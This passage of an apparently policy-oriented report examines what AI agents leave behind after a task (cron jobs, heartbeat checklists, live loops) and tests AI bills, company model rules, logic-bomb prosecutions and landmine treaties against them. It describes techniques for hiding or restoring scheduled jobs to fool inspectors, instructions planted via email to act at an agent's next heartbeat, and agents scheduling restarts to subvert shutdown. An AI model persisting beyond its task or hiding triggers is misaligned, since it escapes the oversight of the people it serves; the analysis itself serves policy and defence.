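Copied model weights are easy to classify because they are stored data until someone loads and runs them. That puts them in the same category as Ana's notes file, although a person could do far more harm with a stolen copy of a leading model than with anything in the notes. The category describes how a leftover might come to act, not how much harm it could do, and for weights the potential harm matters more.

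Raizada and colleagues also separate replication from persistence. An agent that copies its code into a neighbouring container gets level 2 for replication but level 0 for persistence, because the copy isn't running. If the agent uses a model like GPT-5, the copied code is presumably only the runtime, because the agent reaches the model over the internet and has no access to the weights. The model's provider could make the copy useless by refusing its requests.

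### Where an inspector looks

MITRE's ATT&CK has one category for programs that start on a schedule and another for programs that start on an event, such as a login or an application opening. MITRE wrote both with attackers in mind, but what an overzealous agent leaves behind ends up in the same places.

| Leftover | Where to look | What an inspector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Cron lists and systemd timers on Linux, the LaunchAgents and LaunchDaemons folders on a Mac, Task Scheduler on Windows | Hidden jobs, and jobs that someone altered and then restored |
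| Event triggers on the machine | Login settings, document macros, the build rules of software projects | Triggers inside files that look like ordinary work |
| Running processes | The process list | Paused sandboxes, and functions between calls |
| Triggers hosted elsewhere | The provider's account pages and logs | Accounts the inspector doesn't know about |
| Stored text | Memory files, checklists, saved prompts | What the text will mean to the model that reads it |

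MITRE's detection rules pair the creation of a job with what the job later runs, and look for unexpected accounts, odd hours and unfamiliar programs, rather than raising an alarm over every new job. Agents are hard to catch this way because they often work under their user's account. Ana's cron job belongs to her account and starts a small program every hour on the hour. Cron's list doesn't record who wrote each line, so to tell the agent's jobs from her own, Ana would need a record made when each job was created.

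Lists can also be wrong. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) describes how an attacker with full control of a Windows machine can hide a job from the usual lists by deleting one registry value. In the SolarWinds attack, the hacking group APT29 changed a legitimate job to run the group's tools, then restored the original settings. Comparing lists from before and after would have shown no difference. A merely careless agent is unlikely to do either and more likely to leave a job disabled. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* notes that its list leaves out disabled jobs unless the user adds `--all`.

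Still, schedules and processes have a definite form. A job either is or isn't due at three o'clock, and an inspector can follow its command to see what it starts. A text file is easier to find than to interpret. Somebody has to judge whether "check every hour until Friday" records an old request or is an order to the next reader, and that depends on which model reads it and what else is in its input. The failure of Hermes's scanner in the tests by Xu and colleagues suggests that automatic scanning hasn't solved this problem.

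Triggers hosted by another company have the opposite problem, because they are definite but stored elsewhere. Anthropic's cloud tasks don't need the user's computer, so a thorough search of Ana's laptop might turn up nothing, and the evidence would be with the provider. For functions on AWS, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Serverless Execution (T1648)* points to the logs that record when someone creates a function, changes its settings or calls it. An ordinary user would have to log in to every service the agent had access to and look for a list of automations, if the service has one.

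### What to remove first

One kind of leftover can turn into another in a single step. The reboot stopped Ana's running script and left only its code file, and an `@reboot` line in cron's list would have run that file as a process again. Disabling a job in OpenClaw leaves its definition in a database, and one command can enable the job again.

Even a user's repeated requests can become a trigger. When a user asks for similar work several times, OpenClaw prompts its agent to offer to schedule it. If the user agrees to a plain description of the schedule, the agent creates the job, runs it once as a test and removes it if the test fails. The job is deliberately active from the start. According to OpenClaw's documentation, leaving it disabled would be worse, because the scheduler reports failures only for active jobs and a disabled one would go unnoticed.

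Because of these conversions, the order of a clean-up matters. Suppose Ana's cron line started the looping script itself. If she killed the script at five to three, cron would start a new one at three, so she should disable the trigger first. According to *systemctl(1)*, when someone stops a service that something else can still start, systemd shows a warning that names the triggers.

OpenClaw can bring back a stopped job in several ways. Pressing Stop ends the current run, but a recurring job will still start its next run on schedule. If the Gateway restarts during a timed agent job, OpenClaw normally retries the job once, unless it had already begun delivering its result. By default, OpenClaw also catches up on recurring jobs that came due while the Gateway was down. These features are sensible for someone who wants a morning briefing, but they mean that switching everything off and on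 again doesn't have the same effect as deleting the job.

The processes come next, because deleting a cron line does not stop a copy of the program that is already running, although removing a job in OpenClaw does cancel its current run. A program that is still running can put its own trigger back, so the list of triggers is worth checking again once the processes are gone. If the software is designed to do this, suspending the process before deleting anything would be safer. Linux can suspend a process without ending it.

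Data is the last thing to remove, and only some of it has to go. Monday's price can stay because it can't restart anything. The script should go because its code could run again. So should the line in HEARTBEAT.md, which could draw the agent's attention back to the task, and the words "check every hour until Friday", which could lead a helpful agent to rebuild the cron job. Saved logins and keys should go too, because later agents can use them, as they did in OpenAI's July incident. The files may be the best record of what the agent set up, which is a practical reason to keep them until the end.

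This order has exceptions. If a live timer reads a checklist every half hour, emptying the checklist is one way to disable the trigger, so it should happen at the start. If a trigger is on a company's servers and Ana can't find it, revoking the login it uses may be the only thing she can do quickly.

### One item or the whole arrangement?

Most leftovers can be classified well enough one at a time. A finished log is stored data and an hourly cron job is a dormant trigger, whatever else is on the machine. This is convenient because an inspector can count files, jobs and processes, and a rule can refer to identifiable items.

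Classifying items individually fails for the checklist, the copied schedule and the paused sandbox, because each can be active or inert. Its kind depends on the whole arrangement of content, starting event and execution. HEARTBEAT.md is a dormant trigger if it has a working timer and stored data if it doesn't. A durable function is a running process during a step and a dormant trigger during a timed wait. A paused sandbox is stored data if only its owner can resume it, and a dormant trigger if outside activity can. A memory file that the runtime loads into every session is stored data if only a person can open sessions, but not if a heartbeat opens them too. So classification should apply to the arrangement, even though removal has to work on one item at a time.

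An arrangement should include only the readers and starting events that are already in place. Otherwise everything on the disk would count as part of a possible trigger, because somebody might one day write a program that reads it. Under this rule, a stolen copy of a model's weights is stored data, however dangerous it is, until someone sets up a machine to load it.

A harder problem is that each party may see only part of the arrangement. If Ana's saved prompt runs on Anthropic's computers when GitHub reports an event, she knows what she asked for, GitHub knows where it sends its messages, and Anthropic knows what runs when one arrives. An item's classification can also change without anyone changing the item itself. Ana's notes could be stored data all week and become part of a trigger on Friday evening, because an agent working on something else set a timer to read the folder they are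 in.

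## What do AI laws and proposals prohibit?

The best-known AI bills and red-line statements deal with what a model can do, who may release it and whether it may copy itself. They were not written with leftover cron jobs in mind, so applying them to what an agent leaves behind takes some interpretation. We can test their wording on three items from Ana's laptop: the notes file, an hourly job that starts her agent, and a running loop in which a model keeps checking the fare. We chose an hourly job that starts a model because a rule about AI might not apply to a plain script.

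### Copying without human approval

In March 2024, scientists from China and other countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a short list of limits. The first limit in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that would "be able to copy or improve itself" unless a person gives both explicit approval and assistance.

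The words "be able to" mean that a system that could copy itself unaided crosses the line even if it never does so. The next item, on power seeking, covers conduct rather than ability, ruling out "actions to unduly increase" a system's power and influence. IDAIS wants developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines.

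The human part of the test requires both approval and assistance, which makes it stricter than a requirement for approval alone. Suppose Ana's agent asks whether it may copy itself to her second laptop, she types "yes", and it does the rest alone. She has approved the copy but hasn't helped to make it. The statement doesn't define "approval" or "assistance". It also leaves open whether a person can approve a whole series of copies in advance. Ana's Monday request raises the same question about a week of hourly checks.

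This line covers exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so the notes file is clearly outside it. The line probably doesn't cover memory files either, because an agent that "improves itself" by saving a lesson for later sessions creates no new system. A live loop is also outside it, because the same agent carries on. That changes if the loop starts sub-agents, which in some products are further instances of the same program.

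It is less clear whether the prohibition covers the hourly job, because "itself" could mean two things. If it means the model's weights, starting the agent each hour doesn't copy them, since they are already on the provider's servers. If it means the working agent, with its instructions and tools, the job creates a new agent 24 times a day. The wording allows both readings, but the first fits the scientists' concern about replication much better.

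A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, 2025), followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures backed its call for governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers give examples of possible red lines but endorse none of them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

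One example would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. This is close to the Beijing wording but omits "assistance", so Ana's "yes" would be enough. Another would prohibit systems that people can't terminate immediately after losing meaningful control of them.

The termination example is more relevant to what agents leave behind. Ana can kill the live loop in a second once she has found it, so the loop passes. The notes file has nothing to terminate. But pressing Stop in OpenClaw leaves an hourly job on the schedule. Whether Ana has then terminated "the system" depends on whether the system includes its timer, which is unclear from the example.

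### Testing before release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley, a Republican. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill has two cosponsors, one from each party, and went to the commerce committee the day Hawley introduced it.

The bill prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program. It defines deploying as a developer releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside its own custody. Developers must also give the department their code, training data and model weights if it asks. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

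That prohibition covers none of Ana's three leftovers, because she is not a developer and a file or job on her laptop isn't a release. Under the bill, it also doesn't matter whether a human approved an agent's actions. A company complies by joining the program, whatever its agents later do on users' machines.

According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, which sounds like a description of a persistent agent. The definition also requires performance at or above the human level across most tasks. It is used to set what the testing program looks for, and a system that meets it is not illegal for that reason.

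Even as a description, "long" is hard to apply to an agent on a timer. If a heartbeat wakes a model for two minutes every half hour for a year, each run lasts only two minutes, but the agent has been operating all year. A live loop that runs for a year is long by either measure, so two agents that do the same work could be classified differently.

The bill has no rule on what agents leave behind, but its testing program could produce evidence for one. The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include cases where a system operates beyond the scope its operators intended. A cron job that keeps looking up fares for a train that has already left could be a very mild example. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, drawing on the tests' findings about self-replication,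 autonomous decisionmaking and other behaviour.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), on 23 September 2026. It has three main parts.

The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar gave before introducing the bill, had a slightly wider definition. It included systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance, and it required a "broad" range of tasks rather than most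 of them.

The second part is a pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. As Stan describes the scheme, this charter is the only human approval in it, and it applies to the company, so it makes no difference whether Ana approved a particular run of her agent.

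The third part matters most here because it covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such characteristics. The bill bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including deployment inside a company.

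The first of the six traits is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Reason, is hacking into computers. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The sponsors have also named the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which their earlier summary includes among the dangerous capabilities that the new agency would ensure are removed. These accounts describe at most four of the six traits, so one of the others could still mention persistence.

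None of the four is about what an agent leaves behind, but two come close. An agent that rewrites its own startup instructions, or adds a line to its heartbeat checklist, arguably changes its own functions. On that reading, the bill would cover an agent that can set up its own triggers. It would also cover many ordinary products, since all three coding agents tested in *Ring-0 by Default* could rewrite such files. An agent that scheduled its own restart to prevent anyone from switching it off would be subverting shutdown. Ana's agent was not doing this when it scheduled the price check she had asked for.

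In both cases the bill would ban the system that has the ability. The job or file would only be evidence of that ability, so deleting the cron job would not bring anyone into compliance.

The verb "possess" does cover one kind of stored data, a model's weights. A company that kept a banned model's weights on a disk, with no program set up to load them, would presumably still possess the system, as would someone who had downloaded a copy. It is sensible for a ban on dangerous models to start there, since a person could run the model at any time. But this means the bill can prohibit a file that nothing is set to run while allowing an active trigger that starts a model with none of the listed traits.

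### Capacities or acts

Reason's main objection is that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, whether or not it has done any harm. In support, the article quotes the sponsors' September press release, which describes today's models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so if the description is accurate, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have.

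According to a November assessment by METR, Anthropic's models have been getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of this acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but as the article observes, the bill's other verb, "automate", has no such qualifier. Two further complaints are that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", a term it uses once, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

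The sponsors would probably accept much of this description, because they want to stop the systems before anything happens. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the targets "machines humans cannot control". If a machine could disempower humanity, a law that waited for it to act would come too late to be enforced. The penalties follow the same logic, since Sanders and Casar compare their maximum of 20 years in prison with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which is an offence even if nobody uses one.

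Proposals to ban superintelligence have some support from inside the industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

For superintelligence, the sponsors' argument seems strong, though it doesn't justify a list of traits so broad that it accidentally covers current products. If the sponsors mean to cover those products, the bill's title is misleading. The argument applies poorly to what agents leave behind. Any agent with a command line can write a cron job, so banning that capacity would amount to banning all such agents. The reason for acting early is also weaker, since most scheduled jobs do little harm before someone finds and deletes them. An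 inspector can also observe a scheduled job directly, but has to infer a trait like "could accelerate research" from tests.

### Other bills

In September, Cappelletti thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That bill and S. 2938 will lapse when this Congress ends in January, though their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next one. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and said he thought some Republicans might support it.

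Representative Ro Khanna plans a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for violations (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). What either bill prohibits would depend largely on how it defines improvement. If the definition covered only the training of new models, all three of Ana's leftovers would be outside it. A broader definition might cover an agent that edits its own memory.

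A June 2026 amendment to a House bill came closer to describing persistence. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed widening a definition to include an AI process that may show "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy, or shutdown avoidance". An instrumental strategy is one a system adopts because it helps with some other goal. The amendment only changes a definition, so what it would forbid depends on the rest of the bill. Applying the definition would also require someone to work out why an agent left something behind. For example, a job that restarts an agent every morning looks the same in cron's list of scheduled jobs whether the agent wrote it to deliver a briefing or to survive being switched off.

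The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, is the proposal closest in subject to Ana's problem. It would direct the US standards agency NIST to publish guidelines on how organizations can safely deploy AI agents. They could easily cover schedules and clean-up, but Common Dreams notes that they would be voluntary.

Britain also has a bill against superintelligence. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. Because the bill targets the development of superintelligent systems, it is as far from covering Ana's laptop as the American ban is.

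### Rules that companies write for their models

Company rules come closer to covering what agents leave behind, because they are written with working agents in mind. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Under the September 2025 version, a model that works with considerable autonomy needs a scope that it and its user both understand. The scope sets out what the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Each scope must also have an end, which can be a time limit or an event such as the delivery of a result. The model must then stop acting unless the user explicitly renews the scope.

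The rule works well for Ana's request. "Until Friday" sets the end of the scope, so the live loop should finish on Friday. If the hourly job starts the model on Saturday, the model should do nothing further about the ticket. But the rule governs only what the model does once it is running. The timer will start the model again an hour later, and the Model Spec doesn't apply to a plain script that the model left behind.

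The rule is also hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's own products, because ChatGPT's scheduled tasks have a "Never end" setting. Each run could be treated as a separate assignment that ends when the model delivers its report, but then the required end would place no limit on the series.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and behavior the company wants its model Claude to have. It says Claude should not undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down, or try to escape human control by copying itself elsewhere. A passage more relevant to Ana's case says that if Claude notices a process is continuing that no human is aware of, it may bring the work to an orderly close, or should at least seek a person's attention before continuing.

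Under the constitution, the memories Claude writes for later sessions should also be clear, and any approvals in them should be easy to verify. By that standard, "check every hour until Friday" is a poor note. "Ana asked on Monday 7 December for hourly checks until Friday" would be better, because the next session could see who asked, when and for how long. Similarly, when Claude works with other agents and one passes on an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that somebody approved.

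Both companies rely mainly on training to make their models follow these documents, so a rule can fail whenever the model misjudges a situation. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, warnings in the prompt did little to stop planted tasks that were already scheduled. Training may work better than a warning, but neither removes the timer that starts these tasks.

### The three leftovers under each text

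| Text | Notes file | Recurring job that wakes a model | Live agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | Not covered | Unclear; a new session might count as a copy | Not covered, unless it can copy itself |
| Global Call's examples | Not covered | Unclear; stopping one run leaves the schedule | Not covered, if people can stop it at once |
| S. 2938 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
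| S. 5493 | Not covered | Covered if the model has a banned trait | Covered if the model has a banned trait |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (September 2025) | Not covered | Covered while the model is awake | Covered |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Covered, as to how Claude writes it | Unclear; it doesn't mention schedules | Covered if no human knows it is running |

None of these texts distinguishes between stored data, dormant triggers and running processes. The constitution comes closest, with one passage on memories and another on processes that continue unnoticed, but it doesn't mention schedules that start a new session. S. 5493 treats the recurring job and the live loop the same way because its ban depends entirely on the model, so an ordinary chat window with that model would be just as illegal.

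The recurring job is the hardest to classify, with three "unclear" entries out of six. The texts cover systems that copy themselves, resist termination or keep operating, and a job that is idle for most of the hour doesn't obviously do any of these. Only the Model Spec is clear on whether Ana's request on Monday still authorizes a check on Thursday, and under it the authorization lasts until the agreed end.

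## How has the law treated other things that wait to act?

Lawmakers and diplomats dealt with things that wait to act long before AI agents could schedule tasks. American prosecutors have used a computer-crime statute against programmers who left destructive code at their workplaces, two treaties restrict landmines, and governments have argued for more than a decade about weapons that choose their own targets. These rules draw the line between waiting and acting in quite different places.

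### Code that waits to do damage

A logic bomb is code that lies dormant until a condition is met and then does damage. Davis Lu planted one at the Ohio company where he worked as a software developer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, he began sabotaging the company's systems in 2018, after a reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. Some of his code ran in infinite loops that crashed servers. Another piece, IsDLEnabledinAD (short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory"), was a dormant trigger that would lock everyone out if his name disappeared from Active Directory, the company's list of user accounts.

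On 9 September 2019 the company dismissed Lu and disabled his account, and the code locked out thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. Varona (2025) reports in *Coder Gets 4 Years For 'Kill Switch' On Ex-Employer's System* that he asked for a new trial but did not get one. In August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

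Section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems, so locking people out is enough even if every file survives. Protected computers include any that affect interstate or foreign commerce, which covers almost every machine on the internet.

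A person commits this offence by intentionally causing damage without authorization, even if they were authorized to access the computer. Lu was allowed on the system because he had a login and a job writing code, but nobody had allowed him to lock out his colleagues. (Two neighbouring offences, which don't require intent to cause damage, apply only to people who had no authorization to access the computer.) The same distinction is useful for agents. Ana let her agent use the command line, and that permission may cover writing a cron job, but it doesn't settle what the job was allowed to do.

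Lu's code fired, but the statute also punishes attempts, for which American courts generally require an intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. The maximum for a first offence of intentional damage is usually ten years if it causes one of several listed harms, such as $5,000 of losses within a year or damage to ten protected computers. The same maximum applies to an attempt that "would, if completed, have caused" such a harm, so the court has to work out what would have happened if the trigger had fired.

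The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting “Logic Bomb”* (2008) describes the case of Yung-Hsun Lin, a systems administrator at Medco, a company that handled prescriptions. Fearing layoffs, Lin set a script to wipe more than 70 servers on his birthday, 23 April 2004. The databases at risk included one that pharmacists used to check for dangerous combinations of drugs. The script failed on the day. Lin still had his job, but he reset the script for his next birthday, and a colleague investigating a system error found it on 1 January 2005. Lin went to prison for 30 months and had to pay Medco $81,200. The statute counts the cost of responding to an offence as a loss, so a trigger can cause a loss even if it never fires.

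Rajendrasinh Makwana's code lay dormant for even less time. He planted it at the mortgage company Fannie Mae on 24 October 2008, set to run on 31 January, and an engineer found it five days later, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Maryland UNIX Engineer Convicted of Attempting to Destroy Fannie Mae Data*. His sentence of 41 months (U.S. Department of Justice, *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison*, 2010) was only seven months shorter than Lu's. Sentences depend on many other things, but the fact that his code never ran evidently didn't help Makwana much.

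If the damage has already happened, prosecutors have to prove the loss. In *United States v. Umeti* (Agee, 2026), a man whose group had sent malware to businesses argued on appeal, among other things, that the government had not proved $5,000 of qualifying losses. The federal appeals court rejected his other arguments but reversed in part and ordered a new sentence. In an attempt case, the loss never occurred, and establishing what it would have been may be easier or harder depending on how plainly the code shows what it would have done.

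For software agents, these cases show that a law can cover a dormant trigger before it fires, but also that such a law depends heavily on intent. Lin's script and Ana's price watch both relied on a scheduled time and a command, so an inspector who looked only at the timing could not have told which was criminal. The statute doesn't cover ordinary scheduled jobs because the people who write them don't intend to damage anything.

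The offence fits a malicious outsider reasonably well. Someone who emails an agent an instruction to delete its user's files at the next heartbeat has sent "information" with intent to cause damage, and has probably committed an attempt even if the agent never carries out the instruction. An instruction to forward the files fits less well, because copying data leaves it intact and available. Prosecutors would more likely use the part of the statute on obtaining information through unauthorized access.

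The statute fits poorly when an agent creates a harmful job by mistake, because nobody intended the damage. Victims can sue violators, but the statute excludes claims for negligent design of software, so it would be little help against the maker of such an agent.

Lu's case also shows that revoking a login during clean-up can set off a trigger. Revoking a login stops triggers that need it, but Lu's was written to run when the login was revoked. An agent that is merely overzealous is unlikely to write such a condition, but where someone suspects sabotage, it makes sense to look for triggers before disabling the account.

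### Mines and the person who sets them off

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. The text published by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. The definition depends on what sets the mine off. If a soldier watches the road and presses a switch, the same explosive is not an anti-personnel mine, because a person decides on that explosion.

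The older *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It separates mines from "other devices", which are explosives that someone sets off by hand or by remote control, or that go off after a lapse of time. A time bomb is therefore in the same category as a bomb with a switch, even though the person who laid it is not there when it explodes. That person chose the moment, whereas the victim of a mine sets it off without knowing.

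Landmine law doesn't treat every trigger alike. By analogy, Ana's cron job would count as a time bomb, and an agent that starts whenever a stranger's email arrives would be closer to a mine. The distinction is useful for software because an outsider who sends the email can choose both when the agent starts and what text it receives.

Definitions based on purpose leave gaps. Amended Protocol II covers all landmines, but it counts a mine as anti-personnel only if it is "primarily" designed for people to set off. The Ottawa Convention omits that word. A mine with two purposes might therefore not fall under the Protocol's stricter rules for anti-personnel mines. Canada's law on the convention covers mines "altered or intended" for this use as well as those designed for it. It still doesn't count an anti-vehicle mine as anti-personnel just because it has an anti-handling device, even though a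 person can set the device off by tampering with the mine. A rule about triggers "designed to start an agent" would lead to similar arguments about, for example, a monitoring script that starts a model only when it finds an error.

### How long a mine may wait

Amended Protocol II limits how long many anti-personnel mines can stay dangerous, but doesn't ban anti-personnel mines outright. These mines must self-destruct and, as a back-up, self-deactivate when a part they need, such as a battery, runs out for good. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with the back-up, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine 120 days after someone lays them.

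In a field of 10,000 mines, at most 1,000 could remain after 30 days and at most ten could still work after 120. If none of the remaining mines destroyed themselves in the meantime, the back-up could fail in only 1 percent of them:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The limits depend on how an army lays the mines and whether it guards them.

| Anti-personnel mine | Guarding | How long it may wait |
|---|---|---|
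| Delivered by artillery, missile or aircraft | No permanent guard required | The 30-day and 120-day limits apply |
| Laid by hand outside a marked area | No permanent guard required | The same limits apply |
| Laid by hand inside a marked area | Fencing or similar protection, and monitoring by soldiers | No fixed limit, but the army must clear the mines before it abandons the area |
| Throws fragments in one direction, close to the unit that laid it | Monitoring by soldiers, without a fence | 72 hours, after which it needs the marked area or must meet the limits |

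An army may leave a mine active for years if soldiers guard it. Otherwise the mine has to stop working by itself, unless the army hands the area over to another state's forces and they accept responsibility for guarding and clearing the mines. Ana's cron job had neither safeguard, since she wasn't watching it and it had no end date.

The Protocol also requires armies to record the type and number of mines, their fuses and lifetimes, and the date and time of laying, and to keep copies of these records somewhere safe. Cron's list, by contrast, doesn't even record which program added a line. After active hostilities end, whoever controls an area has to clear or maintain the mines there, and a party that laid mines in an area it has since lost must help if the new controller permits it. As with mines in lost territory, the party that set the trigger for a job on a cloud provider's servers is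 not the party that controls the servers.

The failure rates apply less well to software. Mines tend to fail one at a time, because of a bad fuse or battery, so it makes sense to test a batch and count the failures. Copies of a program share the same faults, so if an agent writes a price watch with a mistake in its date check and 10,000 people install it, all 10,000 copies may run past their Friday deadline. But software is much easier to recall than a mine, at least for a company that runs the scheduler and can delete every expired job at once.

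Mines and software triggers also differ in the harm they do. An anti-personnel mine explodes once and is meant to injure someone, while a cron job can run thousands of times without hurting anyone, and people want many of these jobs, including backups and reminders. The Ottawa Convention bans even mines that would have expired on time, which is defensible for a device whose whole purpose is injury. An equally broad ban on software triggers would mostly remove useful ones. The Protocol's limit on how long a mine can wait is a better model, though its periods of 30 and 120 days are little help in setting the right limit for a fare check.

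### Weapons that act after activation

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new directive drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

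This definition depends on what a weapon can do without another human decision after a person activates it. Ana's request on Monday resembles an activation because every later check follows from it. A weapon is still autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it. By the same reasoning, Ana's agent would still be acting without a new request even if she watched it all week, ready to stop it.

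But the Pentagon's definition also requires the weapon to select its targets. Applied to agents, it would cover a trigger that starts a model with some freedom of action, such as a timer that starts a model that can decide to book a bus instead of a train. It would leave out most fixed scripts, however long they wait, such as one that looks up the same train every hour. It would also miss Lin's script, which could have wiped 70 servers without making any choices.

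The directive requires a review process and "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. The quoted phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had taken action against Anthropic for refusing to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions but acknowledges that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

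A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Other systems would have to let humans supervise them and intervene or terminate, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang considered the Senate text's path to final passage uncertain. The Pentagon has meanwhile kept expanding its work on autonomous warfare. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on preparations for a command devoted to it.

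Many states at the United Nations favour a similar division (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). One tier of rules would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war, and another would restrict the rest. States disagree about which weapons belong in which tier and about the basic description of the weapons. India, Japan and Singapore want the description to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most others think that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Support has grown for requiring "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but the United States does not accept that existing law requires it.

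States confronted these disagreements in November at a conference of the CCW. The CCW has 128 member states, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, but CCW decisions need consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of talks, when Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase was gone. States agreed only to work on "an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

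The two-tier approach suits software better than a complete ban because it can prohibit a few uses and put conditions on many others. A rule for agents could forbid certain unattended actions and require a stop control and a log for the rest. Because armies buy weapons in programmes, officials can review the weapons before anyone uses them. But an agent can write a new trigger in seconds, so reviewing each one would be unworkable, and any prior testing would have to cover the agent or the scheduler instead.

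## Is the ability to start without a new human request the right line?

Landmine law lets some mines stay in place for years under guard and makes most unguarded ones expire. A simpler rule for AI agents would forbid unattended waiting altogether. When its task ends, an agent could leave stored data but no triggers or processes. Triggers and processes are self-starting, meaning they can begin to act without a new human request. Ana's agent could leave its notes file but would have to remove the cron job and the script.

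The rule has to define when a task ends, and we treat a task as over when the agent reports back and its session closes. Ana's cron job therefore breaks the rule from Monday evening. If we instead counted her task as watching the price until Friday, the job would not break the rule until Saturday. But a user could then get any trigger allowed by asking for a task with no end, and the rule would prohibit very little.

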